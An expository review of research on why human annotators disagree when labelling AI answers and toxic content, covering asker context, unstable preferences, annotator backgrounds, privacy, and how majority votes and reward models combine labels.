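Malaviya and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the usual one, models and annotators see only the request. In the second, annotators also see the asker's needs, but the models don't. In the third, both see them. For each of 100 requests, three people judged the answers from three pairs of models in all three arrangements, for a total of 2,700 ratings.

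The table gives the percentage of requests on which most annotators preferred each model. The rest were ties, and the team left out requests without a majority.

| Models compared | Nobody sees the needs | Only annotators see them | Models and annotators see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40 to 49 | 41 to 51 | 53 to 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama 3.1 405B | 59 to 38 | 46 to 36 | 56 to 24 |
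| Gemma 2 27B against Jamba 1.5 Large | 39 to 54 | 37 to 50 | 49 to 34 |

The ranking reversed for two of the three pairs, but only when the models had also seen the needs and written new answers. GPT-4o may simply have been better than Gemini at following a list of requirements. The middle column is a better test of what annotators lose when they don't know the asker, because the models wrote those answers without seeing the needs, as in the first column. Each pair had the same winner in both columns, though individual verdicts may have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

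The sample is also small. GPT-4o's initial loss works out to 33 requests won and 40 lost, and coin tosses would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

Annotators agreed slightly more when they knew the asker's needs. Malaviya's team measured agreement as the share of votes that matched the majority. It rose from 66–71% to 71–75% when only annotators saw the needs, and to 74–76% when the models saw them too. Only one of these six increases was statistically significant, the one for Claude and Llama when both annotators and models saw the needs. The starting level was low, since three people choosing at random between "first", "second" and "tie" would average 63%.

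Model judges' rankings changed more. When only the judges were given the asker's needs, their ranking reversed for all three pairs, although Claude and Llama had been almost level before. But the judges' instructions had also changed: they were now told to choose the answer that "incorporates more of the constraints from the context", instead of just saying which answer was better.

The human annotators' task changed in a similar way. Before giving an overall preference, those who saw the needs had to check whether each answer met each one, which meant 18 checks for nine needs and two answers. The team also found that annotators who saw the needs justified their choices less often by style, length or formatting. The share of such justifications fell by five to seven percentage points across human and model judges. The checks may have contributed to this drop, because someone who has just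 checked content 18 times will probably mention content, and might do so even if the needs were somebody else's.

Two more groups would separate the effect of the information about the asker from the effect of the checklist. One would read a short paragraph describing the asker's needs and state a preference without using a checklist. The other would use a checklist of general qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, without learning anything about the asker.

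Malaviya and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's ordinary answers suited different kinds of users. By its ratings, the answers best suited Western, middle-to-high-income, and young or middle-aged people. Human ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly for income (0.28). If the pattern is right, an annotator who pictures a typical user will tend to overlook the people the answer serves badly.

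### Pairs of answers that swap places

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who calls a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. They think many preference labels, perhaps most, are non-basic, so one more fact about the asker could reverse them.

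To study how context changes preference judgments, researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of answers whose ranking depends entirely on the context. In one example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The answer about vitamins and the history of the dish is better if the essay is for a nutrition class, while the answer about pizza sales is better if it is for a business competition. Every pair comes with two contexts that favour opposite answers, so a reward model that ignores the context can only reach 50% accuracy.

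Existing models scored between 68% and 93% when the context was a short statement of what mattered, and between 63% and 81% when it was a story about the asker. People who checked 100 examples of each kind agreed with the intended answer 97% and 95% of the time, respectively. A small reward model that Pitis's team trained on such pairs reached 98.5% and 96.2%. It may have learned some patterns specific to GPT-4 Turbo, but it also scored highest on pairs that another team built, at 79%, compared with 69% for the next best model.

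Other tests showed that models easily disregard context. The researchers told the models that the goal was to find bad examples and that poor answers should get higher ratings. In 72% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, the reward model UltraRM still chose the answer that people had ordinarily preferred.

Pitis and colleagues also show mathematically why it might pay to collect context. Let *d* be how much better one answer is than the other for the real asker. Let m(c) be a reward model's estimate of that difference when it has the true context, and m(g) its estimate when it has a guess. Then:

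|d − m(g)| ≤ |d − m(c)| + |m(c) − m(g)|

The total error is at most the model's error with the true context plus the change caused by guessing the context wrongly. A model that judges well for any described asker can therefore still fail if it infers the wrong context. The team suggests that, for such a model, money may be better spent on finding out the context than on collecting more rankings.

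GPT-4 invented a plausible context for each of 1,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena, based on the request and the two answers. These contexts raised the accuracy of the team's own model only slightly, from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the voter had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%. This doesn't show that voters had those contexts in mind, because a good writer could invent a need to justify either choice, even one made at random.

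Newer tests separate an answer's fit to a person from its general quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) builds pairs in which one answer follows a particular user's requirements and the other doesn't. Information about the user can also remove a preference instead of reversing it. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), model judges often changed their initial choice to a tie when given a description of the user. Ties between Claude and Llama also rose from 4% to 18% when Malaviya's human annotators learned the user's needs.

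### Asking the person who asked

In these experiments, researchers or models invented the asker, so nobody could say which answer the asker preferred. People who evaluate search engines have long compared askers' judgments with outsiders'. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) explains that they call the person who thought of a search topic a "gold" assessor, someone who is neither its originator nor an expert a "bronze" assessor, and those in between "silver" assessors. *Relevance Judgment Convergence Degree* (2022) cites a study in which the groups' judgments of relevance overlapped by only about a third, measured as the number of documents both groups called relevant divided by the number that at least one did.

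Recent studies of AI assistants tend to replace either the asker or the outsider with a model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used real askers, 87 participants who supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories, along with facts about themselves. For each question, a model wrote one answer using some of those facts and another without them, and the participant chose between the two.

Participants did not clearly prefer personal answers. When the model was normally instructed to use relevant facts, they preferred the personal answer 39% of the time and the impersonal one 42%, and rated the two about equal the rest of the time. When it was instructed to use personal facts wherever possible, they preferred the personal answer 35% of the time and the impersonal one 49%. The researchers had selected questions whose answers depended heavily on the personal facts, so the results don't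 describe everyday use, but they show that someone can need an answer suited to them and still dislike having their details repeated back.

Model judges received the question, both answers and personal facts about the asker. They correctly predicted clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, close to the score from always picking the more popular type of answer. A reward model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%. Its criteria included whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. The improvement therefore came at least partly from learning how people in general want an assistant to use what it knows about them.

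Askers are not perfectly consistent either. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and chose the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. For clear preferences the figure was 74%, and for slight ones 59%. This limits how well any judge can do. If a person gives their usual answer with probability *p* each time, and ties are ignored:

chance of repeating a choice = p² + (1 − p)²

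A repeat rate of 74% gives a *p* of about 0.85, so a judge who always knew the person's usual answer would match about 85% of their recorded choices. The limit could be as low as 74% if people are certain about some pairs and choose at random on others. The model judges' 59.6% is well below either figure, so the askers' inconsistency can't account for all of the models' failures. But the repeat rate comes from only ten people.

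Human outsiders find the task difficult too. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators read two conversations and guessed which system the user would find more satisfying. They agreed 47% of the time, with a kappa of 0.19. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) compared two human annotators' satisfaction ratings with those of a model simulating the user. Each annotator's rating on a five-point scale exactly matched the simulated user's in about 37% of cases. It isn't clear who was wrong when they differed, since a simulated user has no real satisfaction to report.

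Outsiders can also agree with one another without being right about the user. *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (2026) asked users about the helpfulness and privacy of answers in sensitive situations. The users disagreed widely about identical answers. Five model judges largely agreed with one another, but each correlated poorly with the users. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues had outsiders rate transcripts on many qualities, and the ratings largely reflected one general impression. Agreement was moderate on usefulness and satisfaction but much weaker on rapport.

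Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found a further difficulty in working out who an asker is from old conversations. Models inferred from one translation request that a user was learning French, and from a cover letter for an invented person that the user had five years of marketing experience. Outside annotators judged the resulting personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while model judges rated them much more highly. The researchers couldn't ask the original users, who might have disagreed with both.

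An alternative is to collect labels from the askers. Cai and Li argue that users are the best experts on answers to their own requests, but that nobody checks the quality of their labels. Most users also don't respond. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) examines 8,880 customer service conversations, and customers rated only 537 of them. A model predicted those ratings from the transcripts with a correlation of about 0.65. It also estimated that customers who left no rating were less satisfied than those who did (2.91 compared with 3.62). A company that relied on volunteered ratings would know what those customers thought but would overestimate how satisfied its customers were overall.

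### Answers made up on the spot

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels record no settled preference, and that researchers should check for one before deciding how to combine labels. They doubt the assumption behind the argument so far, that annotators would have a definite preference if they knew enough about the asker.

Their main concept comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who studied opinion surveys in the 1960s. He found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave barely related answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

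Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish genuine preferences, which should stay the same over time and under different wordings, from non-attitudes, constructed preferences and measurement artifacts. People assemble constructed preferences from whatever they notice at the time. For example, they choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. A label is a measurement artifact when, for instance, an annotator misreads the scale.

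The team proposes four checks:

- whether an annotator gives the same answer to the same item later
- whether they give it when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't
- whether they give it when the answers appear in a different order
- whether their answers to related items fit together

None of these would detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the guideline means "informative". To find such differences in interpretation, the team recommends interviewing annotators or comparing how different groups respond to particular items.

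The researchers applied some of the checks to two datasets. In one, PRISM, 1,396 people held conversations with language models and scored the answers. The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical answers to identical messages at least 15 points apart out of 100. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

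PRISM's participants rated answers to their own messages, so ignorance of the asker can't explain these differences. The earlier conversation might, because Ghafouri's team matched only the message, the answer and the model. One participant thanked a model for its investment advice and scored the same polite reply 100 on one occasion and 50 on another. The advice may have been better on one of those occasions. Ghafouri's team, who considered the exchange without the earlier conversation, saw nothing in it on which to base a preference and called this a non-attitude.

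It is also unclear how common such inconsistency is. The main text reports that 136 of 683 nearly identical pairs in PRISM (20%) are inconsistent, but an appendix using the same similarity threshold reports 24,138 of 43,933 (55%).

In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various requests. The researchers picked three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, and 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it, which is hard to defend. The requests in a second pair are less clearly equivalent. One asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps". An annotator who scored these differently may have been responding to the stated purpose, as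 people did in safety experiments where researchers described one.

The paper's most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Here, however, "inconsistent" doesn't mean that annotators changed their answers. The team grouped the requests by theme and calculated, for each annotator:

inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme / variance of scores in random groups of the same size

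The consistency measure can penalise annotators for making careful distinctions. An annotator who gives every privacy request a similar score looks more consistent than one who sees little harm in asking how a school records grades but a lot in asking for pupils' personal details. The less consistent half of annotators were also more lenient, with harm scores 13 points lower on average, so removing them was bound to make some verdicts stricter.

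The simulation, described in the appendix, repeatedly drew five annotators at a time. Drawing only from the more consistent half reversed 17 of the verdicts reached by drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11. Together these make 28 reversals, or 18.7% of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, so the published figure may be the sum of the two. If so, filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed about 11% of verdicts. To interpret that number, readers would need to know how many verdicts change when a random half of the annotators is removed.

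### Telling the two explanations apart

Missing context and made-up preferences can both produce disagreement, and both can make an annotator change their mind. An annotator who pictures a healthy coffee drinker on Monday and a heart patient on Friday may choose differently for good reasons each time. Some observations would nevertheless favour one explanation over the other:

| Observation | Expected if context is missing | Expected if there is no settled preference |
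|---|---|---|
| Askers judge answers to their own questions twice | They usually repeat their choice | They often change it |
| Outsiders learn the asker's real needs | Their choices move closer to the asker's | Their choices get no closer to the asker's |
| Outsiders receive another person's needs | Their choices move away from the asker's | Their choices get no further from the asker's |
| Annotators may answer "it depends" | They can name the fact it depends on | They can't, or they say they have no opinion |

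Greater agreement among annotators isn't on the list because it would fit either explanation. Annotators with no preference of their own can still agree by applying a stated need as a rule, much as Röttger's annotators agreed once they had detailed guidelines, and Malaviya's checklist would encourage this. The asker's own choice, made before anyone else sees the question, provides an independent standard.

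Existing results suggest that each explanation holds for some items. The high human scores on Pitis's pairs show that people can agree almost unanimously when the context is decisive, although GPT-4 Turbo had written those pairs to be easy. The askers who returned after three days were more consistent about clear preferences than slight ones, as one would expect if some of the slight ones were made up on the spot. If askers keep changing their minds about a pair, no description of their needs will make an outsider's label correct, so a project might as well record a tie.

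People can also have real preferences that they can't describe well. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and Zheng (2026) compared what PRISM's participants had said they valued in an answer with the scores they later gave. People who said that a quality mattered to them favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they didn't favour individual answers that scored higher on measures of that quality taken from the text. If outsiders who know an asker's stated needs still choose differently from the asker, this may be because the asker left out what they actually reward.

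## How annotators' own backgrounds affect their labels

Two annotators can read the same comment, with the same thread and guideline, and still disagree about whether it is toxic. One may have been careless, or they may have different beliefs, group memberships or experiences. A dataset that stores only their labels can't show why they disagreed. Many researchers therefore want projects to record who the annotators were, but they disagree about how much the usual categories, such as age, gender and race, would explain.

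### What researchers report about annotators

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to record what papers from leading NLP conferences reported about their annotators. The model found 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. On a small test set, it matched the agreed human answers (alpha of 0.61) about as well as individual human readers matched one another (0.59).

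For most tasks, the papers reported how the team had recruited annotators (90%) and how many items they labelled (86%). They reported the annotators' language skills for only 24% of tasks, and personal details were mostly rarer still:

| Detail | Tasks reporting it, 2018–2021 | Tasks reporting it, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
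| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Education is less of an exception than it looks, because the model had instructions to count education as reported whenever a paper called its annotators experts. Other tasks that reported education made up only about 3% of the total in the earlier period and 10% in the later one.

Papers on subjective matters such as hate speech gave demographic details somewhat more often, but their reporting was not better overall. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), which covers papers from 2023 to 2025 in which people judged long machine-written texts, also notes that many authors say too little about who those people were.

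Kunilovskaya's team selected papers by keywords such as "human evaluation", so the true rates across the field may be lower. They also examined papers rather than data files, and a statement that half the annotators were women doesn't show which labels the women gave.

### Beliefs about race and ratings of racist posts

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 American crowdworkers how offensive and how racist they personally found the same 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swear words that didn't refer to any group. The workers then answered questions about their beliefs, including a set that measured what the researchers call racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

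The table shows how strongly some of the workers' characteristics correlated with their ratings of how racist the posts were:

| Characteristic | Anti-Black posts | Posts in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (just short of significance) |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | Not significant |

Squaring the correlations shows that racist beliefs account for about a third of the differences between workers in how racist they found the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% of the differences for posts in African American English.

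The workers' own race mattered much less than their beliefs. On average, Black workers rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white workers rated them 3.59. When both effects are converted to the same measure, race accounts for about 1% of the variation in these ratings, while racist beliefs account for 26%. Black and white workers did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English.

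In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators for each post. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, especially when they contained a reclaimed form of the n-word. The annotators' race again made no difference to ratings of the dialect. If this holds more widely, hiring more Black annotators without considering annotators' beliefs may not remove the false alarms that researchers have found in toxicity datasets.

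Some of the strong correlations arise because the beliefs and the ratings partly measure the same opinion. One of the anti-Black posts argued that racism isn't a big deal because Italians had once suffered it too. Someone who denies racial inequality may agree with that post and so be unlikely to call it racist. This makes the correlation less surprising, but it still matters to anyone who uses the labels, because "not racist" may record an annotator's agreement with the post.

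The correlations also describe averages over five posts, which vary less than single labels. The workers answered the questions about beliefs after rating the posts, so some may have tried to make their answers consistent with their ratings. Sap and colleagues also asked for personal opinions, and detailed rules would probably have led the workers to agree more, as such rules did in Röttger's experiment.

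### Annotators from the groups under discussion

A gay annotator may recognise a veiled insult to gay people that others miss, or know that an alarming phrase is harmless. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues looked for such differences between three groups of American annotators aged 18 to 35. One group identified as African American, another as LGBTQ, and a control group as neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 news comments, giving 382,500 sets of ratings. A third of the comments came from a search for mentions of African Americans and another third from a search for mentions of LGBTQ people.

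The next table compares the control group's odds of applying each label with those of the other two groups. A value below 1 means the control group used the label less often.

| Label | Control compared with LGBTQ group | Control compared with African American group |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.96 | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Attack on identity | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Insult | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Threat | 0.82 | 0.71 |
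| Profanity | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Most of these differences are small. If the LGBTQ group labeled 20% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 0.96 means the control group would label a little over 19% toxic. The largest difference is in threat labels. If the African American group saw a threat in 5% of comments, the control group would see one in 3.6%.

Two groups can have similar average scores overall and still disagree about particular comments, because one group may be stricter on some and more lenient on others. Goyal's team found that the African American and control groups' average toxicity scores were at least one point apart, on a four-point scale, for 12.4% of comments. The figure for the LGBTQ group was 12.5%, and the differences went in both directions. Of the comments with gaps this large, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those on which the groups' averages were equal.

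But small groups often differ by chance. When individual scores for a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the average scores of two groups of five people from the same population will differ by a point or more over a tenth of the time. Goyal and colleagues had no second control group to measure how often this happened. The comments that mention identities may also be harder to judge, which would produce larger gaps between any two groups. Their public data include every individual rating, so other researchers can compare the gaps between the groups with those between random sets of annotators.

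### The same conversations for everyone, or their own

A dataset with many more annotators per item reduces this problem. DICES-350 contains safety ratings of 350 conversations between people and chatbots. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses the dataset's 36,050 ratings by 104 annotators (about 103 per conversation), along with each annotator's age, gender, race and education.

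DICES has about 50 annotators of each gender. When opinion on a conversation is evenly split, chance alone will typically put groups of that size about 10 percentage points apart, compared with 32 points for groups of five like Goyal's. DICES can therefore reveal much smaller differences between broad groups, but its 104 annotators include too few people of any particular combination of age, race and education level to compare narrow ones.

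PRISM, the collection of scored chatbot answers in which Ghafouri's team looked for inconsistent labels, includes a profile of each participant, so researchers can study whether different kinds of people prefer different answers. But participants scored answers to their own messages. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about programming, their scores could differ because the models were better at one subject, even if everyone had the same preferences.

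DICES avoids this difficulty by giving everyone the same conversations, but its annotators judged answers given to other people. A preference dataset could combine the two designs by having participants score answers to their own questions and then answers to a shared set of other people's questions. Differences in scores on the shared set couldn't come from the choice of questions.

### How averages can differ when categories predict badly

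Suppose that 55 of every 100 younger annotators would call a certain comment toxic, and 45 of every 100 older ones. A survey of a few thousand people would establish this difference beyond reasonable doubt. But someone who used it to guess each person's label from their age would be right only 55% of the time, and tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. If the two groups are the same size, the share of the variation in labels that age explains is:

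share explained = (0.55 − 0.50)² / (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.01

The other 99% is variation among people of similar age. Assuming that each member of a group behaves like the group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

The difference still matters to a project that hires mostly from one group. A majority of five younger annotators would choose "toxic" 59% of the time, compared with 41% for five older ones. A project can have good reason to recruit a varied group of annotators even if it can infer little about any one of them from their demographic group.

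Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, analysed 44,813 annotation records for comments about people of colour and found that the kinds of words associated with high hate-speech scores depended on the annotator's race. The result was far beyond the usual threshold for significance, but it explained only about 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for the words themselves and the average difference between white annotators and annotators of colour.

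### Predicting what one annotator will say

If demographic categories carried much information about individual annotators, a program given those categories should predict each annotator's labels better. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. Its basic program had a shared part that processed the comment and a small separate part for each annotator that learned that person's habits.

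They then added parts shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a check, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes. The real groups did not predict labels significantly better than the basic program or the random groups. For women's labels, for example, the program's F1 score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones.

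This program already had each person's earlier labels. Knowing that an annotator is a woman may add nothing once the program has 15 of her judgments, but it could still help with someone whose judgments it doesn't have. The 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues also tested that case, training a language model, Llama 3 8B, on 147,297 labels from five datasets covering safety (the DICES ratings), offensiveness, politeness, intimacy and sentiment.

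The model predicted labels from the text alone or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both. When the model had already seen other labels from the same annotators, demographics improved its predictions a little. The identification number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number didn't help substantially. For annotators the model had never seen, predictions from the text alone were about as good as those that used the added information.

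The small improvement came mainly from people whose combination of details was unique in the dataset. If only one annotator was a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identified her. The model learned how she labeled and could not apply what it learned to other Hispanic women.

These results are strong evidence that a few broad categories aren't enough to simulate an annotator, but weaker evidence that backgrounds don't matter. Neither program received information about people's beliefs, which were the best predictors in Sap's study. The 2023 paper used general comments, and it says group membership should help more with comments about the groups in question. A model may also miss a real pattern if the dataset has only a few people of each kind.

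### One strict person and many strict labels

Some of the differences that earlier studies reported between groups of annotators may come from counting each rating as separate evidence, even when one person gave many of them. In the POPQUORN dataset, 262 annotators gave 13,036 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, or about 50 each. If one older man is unusually strict, his 50 ratings will all be high. Treating them as 50 separate pieces of evidence about older men greatly overstates the evidence, because they all come from one man.

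In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed POPQUORN with a statistical model that gave each annotator their own general level of strictness and each comment its own general level of offensiveness. The model also shrank small and uncertain effects towards zero. They counted an effect as surviving if its range of plausible values after this shrinkage excluded zero.

No annotator characteristic, including gender, age, ethnicity, politics, occupation and education, had a detectable effect on its own. The original study of POPQUORN had reported such effects, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because their analysis allowed for each annotator's strictness. Goyal's study may have the same weakness as the original, because its regression had too few terms to estimate each annotator's strictness separately. Its tests may therefore have overstated how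 certain the small differences between groups were.

POPQUORN did find two effects that depended on both the annotator and the text. Hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more, and men and women responded differently to comments that named people, such as politicians. An average over all comments can miss effects like these. If older people are stricter only about slurs, their average rating may hardly differ from other people's.

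The team found a similar pattern in a hate-speech dataset, where again no characteristic survived on its own. In a larger collection from several countries, the only characteristic that did was how much annotators valued protecting others from harm, and its effect survived in both of two random halves of the annotators. In the last dataset, the only characteristics that survived on their own in all three samples were opinions about the particular comment, such as whether a website should remove it, and asking for those is almost the same as asking for the label again.

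An effect that was removed may still exist, because the method is designed to remove weak effects and 262 people may be too few to detect a modest one. The results do fit Sap's, however, in that characteristics closer to the judgment itself, such as beliefs about harm, predict labels better than age or gender.

*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared about 220,000 human labels from five datasets with labels from two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Annotators' gender and ethnicity explained very little of whether a model's label matched a person's, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 0 means no explanatory power. The score rose to 0.213 when the researchers added other factors, such as how difficult the text was and how strict the annotator was. But a better fit was to be expected, because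 they calculated those factors from the annotators' labels.

Even so, both models matched white annotators better than Black annotators in all five datasets when the researchers averaged each group's labels. No other difference between groups was as consistent. A company that replaced its annotators with one of these models would therefore have moved its labels slightly but repeatedly towards white annotators' views.

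### Talking about experience before labelling

A form that records someone as an immigrant doesn't show whether they were thinking about immigration when they labelled a post. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested whether recalling relevant personal experience first changes how annotators label posts. Each of their 104 annotators rated ten posts about immigration, religion or gender on a scale from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful).

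Before labelling, 60 annotators read a short story about a local dispute, such as a town meeting on housing for migrants. An AI interviewer then asked them up to five questions about their connection to the subject. A model turned their answers into a short first-person account, which they could reread while labelling. The other 44 labelled the posts without this preparation.

| | Interview first | No interview |
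|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Posts rated "clearly harmful" | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Relevance to own identity or experience (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Agreement (alpha) | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Munir and colleagues conclude that ordinary labelling tasks leave some of annotators' relevant knowledge unused. In a sample of 240 written explanations, 51% of those by interviewed annotators drew on the annotator's own experience, their group or a type of argument they recognised, compared with 21% of those by other annotators. Some annotators drew on experience other than what the team had recruited them for. For example, people who had joined as straight men to judge posts about gender wrote about social class or where they grew up.

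By contrast, immigrants, members of minority religions and others recruited for their direct experience rated the posts no more harmful than people without that experience. If the average difference is this small, a project that records only which group an annotator belongs to will miss something that a short conversation brings out.

Annotators may also have inferred from the interview what the researchers wanted. Someone who has just spent several minutes explaining how a subject affects their life could reasonably assume that they should find the posts personal and take offence seriously. Munir's team accept that the higher harm ratings fit this explanation. Their main argument against it is that agreement between annotators fell, whereas pressure towards a particular answer should have increased it.

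That argument is only partly convincing. The interview encouraged people to use their own histories, which differ, so following that hint could also make their answers differ. The results for posts about gender are better evidence, because their average harm rating hardly changed (2.94 without the interview, 2.88 with it) but the ratings became more spread out than for any other subject. Simple pressure to be harsher would have raised the average. For posts about religion, though, the average rose from 2.53 to 3.33 with little change in spread, which is what such pressure would produce. Each of these comparisons involves only six to ten posts.

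The choice of posts makes the result even harder to interpret. The researchers wrote the posts for the study and kept only those that looked like ordinary opinion but that someone with direct experience would plausibly read differently. They say the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary material. The study also included no plainly harmless posts, so nobody can tell whether the interview helped annotators notice hidden hostility or made them suspicious of everything.

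A further experiment could add harmless posts and a group that talks to the interviewer about an unrelated subject, such as cooking. If the interview brings out relevant knowledge, it should raise ratings of veiled attacks but not of harmless posts, and a chat about cooking should raise neither. The researchers would also need independent evidence of which posts were attacks, which is difficult to get for posts that nobody wrote sincerely.

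### The privacy cost of keeping the annotator

The details about annotators that best explain their labels are also among the most sensitive. Many people would object to a public file that listed their politics or their score on a scale of racist beliefs, though few would mind it listing their age group. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective tasks report age, gender, nationality and political orientation where relevant, but they warn against collecting sensitive information when it is unnecessary or unsafe.

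Even ordinary details can identify people in combination. Suppose a dataset records two genders, ten age bands, five ethnic groups and five levels of education, which makes 500 possible combinations. If 262 annotators, the number in POPQUORN, were spread evenly over them, the expected share with a combination to themselves would be:

share who are unique = (1 − 1/500)^261 = 0.59

Many annotators share the most common combinations of demographic traits, so the people most likely to stand out are members of minorities, whose views these records are often meant to preserve. Even without a name in the file, a relative or colleague who knows that someone did the work might recognise them from a unique combination. This could be dangerous for the women who do annotation work in secret.

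An annotator's labels can reveal more about them than their profile does. Given the correlations that Sap's team found, a person's ratings of anti-Black posts are a fair guide to their views on race. Interviews like those in Munir's study produce even more personal material. Several participants in that study described discrimination or insecure immigration status. The researchers removed participants' platform ID numbers from the data and check the interview accounts for identifying details before releasing them.

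Goyal's project shows one way to limit the risk to annotators' privacy. An outside company recruited the annotators, knew who they were and told them why their identity mattered. The researchers received only pseudonymous ratings sorted into three groups. They could compare the groups without holding detailed profiles of anyone, but they could not investigate other explanations for differences in the ratings, such as politics.

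A project can also give each annotator a random code and record nothing else about them. In the 2025 experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues, such a code predicted labels better than four personal details. Researchers can use the code to see whether the same person keeps dissenting and to adjust for strict and lenient annotators, as Maurer's team did. They also need it to train models that keep individual labels. But they can't tell from the code alone whether the dissenters have anything in common.

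A project needs to ask annotators about the one or two parts of their background that matter to its task. Annotators of posts in African American English could say whether they speak it, and those who judge medical advice could say whether they have medical training. Asking this is less intrusive than collecting a full profile and probably more useful, though none of these studies compared the two. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) likewise note that knowing more about annotators is sometimes irrelevant and may violate their privacy.

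## What is lost when labels are combined

Even projects that store each annotator's labels under a random code usually combine them. A majority vote combines them before training, while a reward model does so during training by fitting a single set of scores to choices that many people made for different reasons. In both cases, it is possible to work out what information is lost and when the loss changes the result.

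### What a majority vote erases

Besides hiding why annotators disagreed, a majority vote shrinks minority judgments. Suppose one in five possible annotators would call a certain kind of comment toxic. With five annotators per comment, "toxic" wins only if at least three of them share that view:

chance that "toxic" wins = 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

A view that accounts for 20% of the votes therefore gets about 6% of the labels, and hiring more annotators per comment reduces its share further. The same happens if all annotators have identical standards but each pictures a hostile exchange one time in five. If one in five of these comments really is hostile, the individual votes reflect the right proportion, but the majority labels understate it.

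Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that majority labels can also be inconsistent even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose 40% of annotators always find a certain phrase offensive and the rest never do. If three randomly chosen annotators judge each sentence that contains it, about 35% of those sentences will get the majority label "offensive". A classifier's training data would then include the same phrase labelled both ways for no visible reason.

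### One score for everybody

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score *r*, and the chance that someone chooses answer A over answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer).

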